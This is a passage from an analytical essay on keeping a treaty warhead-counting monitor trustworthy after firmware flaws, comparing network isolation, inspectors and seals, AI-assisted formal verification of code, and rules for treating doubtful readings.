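Of the 43 newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user, so an attacker only had to reach the system. To reach a monitor that has no network connection, most outsiders would have to enter the store, bribe someone or tamper with an update on its way there.

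Isolation does not protect the monitor from B, because the monitor is in B's building. It may slow A down, since a leak needs a way out, but the inspectors' visits can provide one. It also lengthens installation, because a person has to bring each update by hand. If the team needed a week instead of three days, the exposure in the emergency calculation would rise from 1 day to 5. Isolation is probably still worth the delay, since it removes most of the attackers and leaves only A and B, the two that the treaty is about.

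### Inspectors and seals

A's inspectors could stand at the door and count containers while the monitor is off. They couldn't measure the containers, because New START-style rules require inspectors to send equipment weeks ahead. If the two states agreed to treat every container that leaves or enters as holding a warhead, the count would err on the cautious side and reveal nothing about the contents. B might object if it regularly moved empty containers, because they would count against its quota.

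Inspectors also need visas, escorts and lodging. A few days' notice is realistic only if a team is always nearby, and B may refuse to have foreign officials living beside a warhead store. Until inspectors arrive, a seal can show whether anyone opened the door. An electronic seal like Sandia's has its own firmware, so it might need an urgent patch at the same time. A passive seal, such as a wire that nobody can cut and rejoin without leaving a trace, has no software, but it can show only that someone opened the door, not what they carried through.

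### Code that comes with a proof

All these remedies deal with flaws after someone finds them. Another approach is to make urgent repairs rare by keeping the code very small and checking it very strictly. *Formal verification* means stating a property of a program in mathematical language and proving that the program has it for every allowed input. It used to take far too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that proving the correctness of seL4, a small core for operating systems, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

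In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that AI could do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the method worked roughly as follows.

1. The researchers took existing fuzz tests, which feed a library varied inputs and watch for a crash.
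2. They converted each test automatically into a general claim that the compiled program will end without a crash on every input of up to 64 megabytes.
3. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a proof of the claim for Rocq, a program that checks proofs.
4. Rocq accepted the proof only if every step followed.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that where a claim was false, Claude had found a bug, and that it prepared repairs for hundreds of these bugs. A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof (some 33 per instruction), far more than any person would read.

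Nobody has to read the proofs, which makes the method attractive for rivals. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. A could write the monitor's repair and its proof, and B could run the proof through its own copy of the checker. Because the proofs concern the compiled binary, the check would also catch anything a doctored compiler had inserted that broke the proved property.

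The choice of property to prove is therefore crucial. White's Friday rule never makes the monitor crash, so proving that the monitor cannot crash would not exclude it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with the same kind of problem in ordinary software, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work and most automated tools don't detect it. In tests of four ways of using AI to find such bugs, the simplest did best.

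A and B could write the rule down as a formal property, which might be that the count rises by one whenever the measurement passes the agreed test and that nothing else, including the date, affects it. A checker could then do what White advises and trace the clock through the program. B would also want a property that the monitor outputs only the count, and always at fixed times. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a firm that sells verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing the specification is now the slow part. For two rivals this is not entirely a drawback, because they would have to argue hard over the specification but mostly only once.

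A repair changes the binary, so it needs a new proof. If the property stays the same, reviewers only have to confirm this and run the checker. If that cut the emergency review to one day, again as an illustration, there would be 1 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 0 exposed days. Nobody has yet tried this on a treaty device.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply only to particular entry points in each library and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The real chip may differ from the model, especially if B built it. A proof about instructions also wouldn't rule out a leak through radio noise or power consumption, or the possibility that someone has moved a detector a few centimetres.

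### The same remedy against two kinds of flaw

How well each remedy works depends on which state the flaw helps:

| Remedy | Flaw that hides containers, which helps B | Flaw that leaks secrets, which helps A |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency route | Works only if B signs | Works only if A signs |
| Right to stop | Works if the door closes too | Stops the leak at once, but A can prolong the closure |
| Reissued older version | Needs B's signature and a version without the flaw | Needs A's signature and a version without the flaw |
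| Two different monitors | The sound one keeps counting | B can switch off the leaking one |
| No network | No help | Makes the leak harder to collect |
| Inspectors or seals | Cover the gap, without measurements | Let movements continue with the monitor off |
| Formal proof | Prevents it if the agreed property covers the count | Prevents leaks through the program's outputs only |

No single remedy fills both columns. A right to stop, with inspectors ready to take over, works best when the rival has not signed, and an emergency route then shortens the time inspectors are needed.

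### What the readings are worth

Once the new version is running, A still has to decide how far to trust the old counts. If four containers pass the door each day (again an invented figure), 26 exposed days leave 104 movements in doubt and one day leaves four. The true number could be much larger, because the flaw was in the monitor for two years and B may have known about it for most of that time.

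The monitor may hold little evidence of whether anyone exploited the flaw. Kutscher describes spies who hid in network devices using malicious code that survived restarts and ordinary clean-ups. The devices had too little storage to keep many traces. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, while companies typically kept their records for only 90. A warhead monitor built like the AVNG would keep no measurements.

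As a compromise, the monitor could keep the raw measurements in B's building, encrypted so that only A and B together could open them. After a repair, the corrected firmware could reprocess the measurements and show only whether each result changed. This would catch a fault in the counting program, but it would not help if an attacker had altered the measurements before the monitor stored them. B would also have to accept a permanent archive of its secrets.

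A could also ask for a recount of everything in the store. That would establish the present number, and a difference from the expected number would be serious evidence. But if B had taken a warhead out and returned it before the recount, the totals would match. The recount would also miss a warhead that had passed through the store on its way to somewhere else.

A leak, by contrast, may not have affected the count, so A can go on relying on it, but no repair can make B's leaked information secret again. If the flaw let someone run code on the monitor, the count may be wrong and information may also have leaked. The repair should then include a new device from a stock that both sides have checked, since an update might leave the intruder's code in place.

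The treaty should settle the status of doubtful readings before either side has a stake in the answer. One workable rule would be to mark them as unconfirmed, count them as proof of neither compliance nor violation, and make a recount automatic. Without such a rule, B could dismiss an unfavorable reading by pointing to a flaw, and A could use the same flaw to dismiss two years of readings that showed B had complied.
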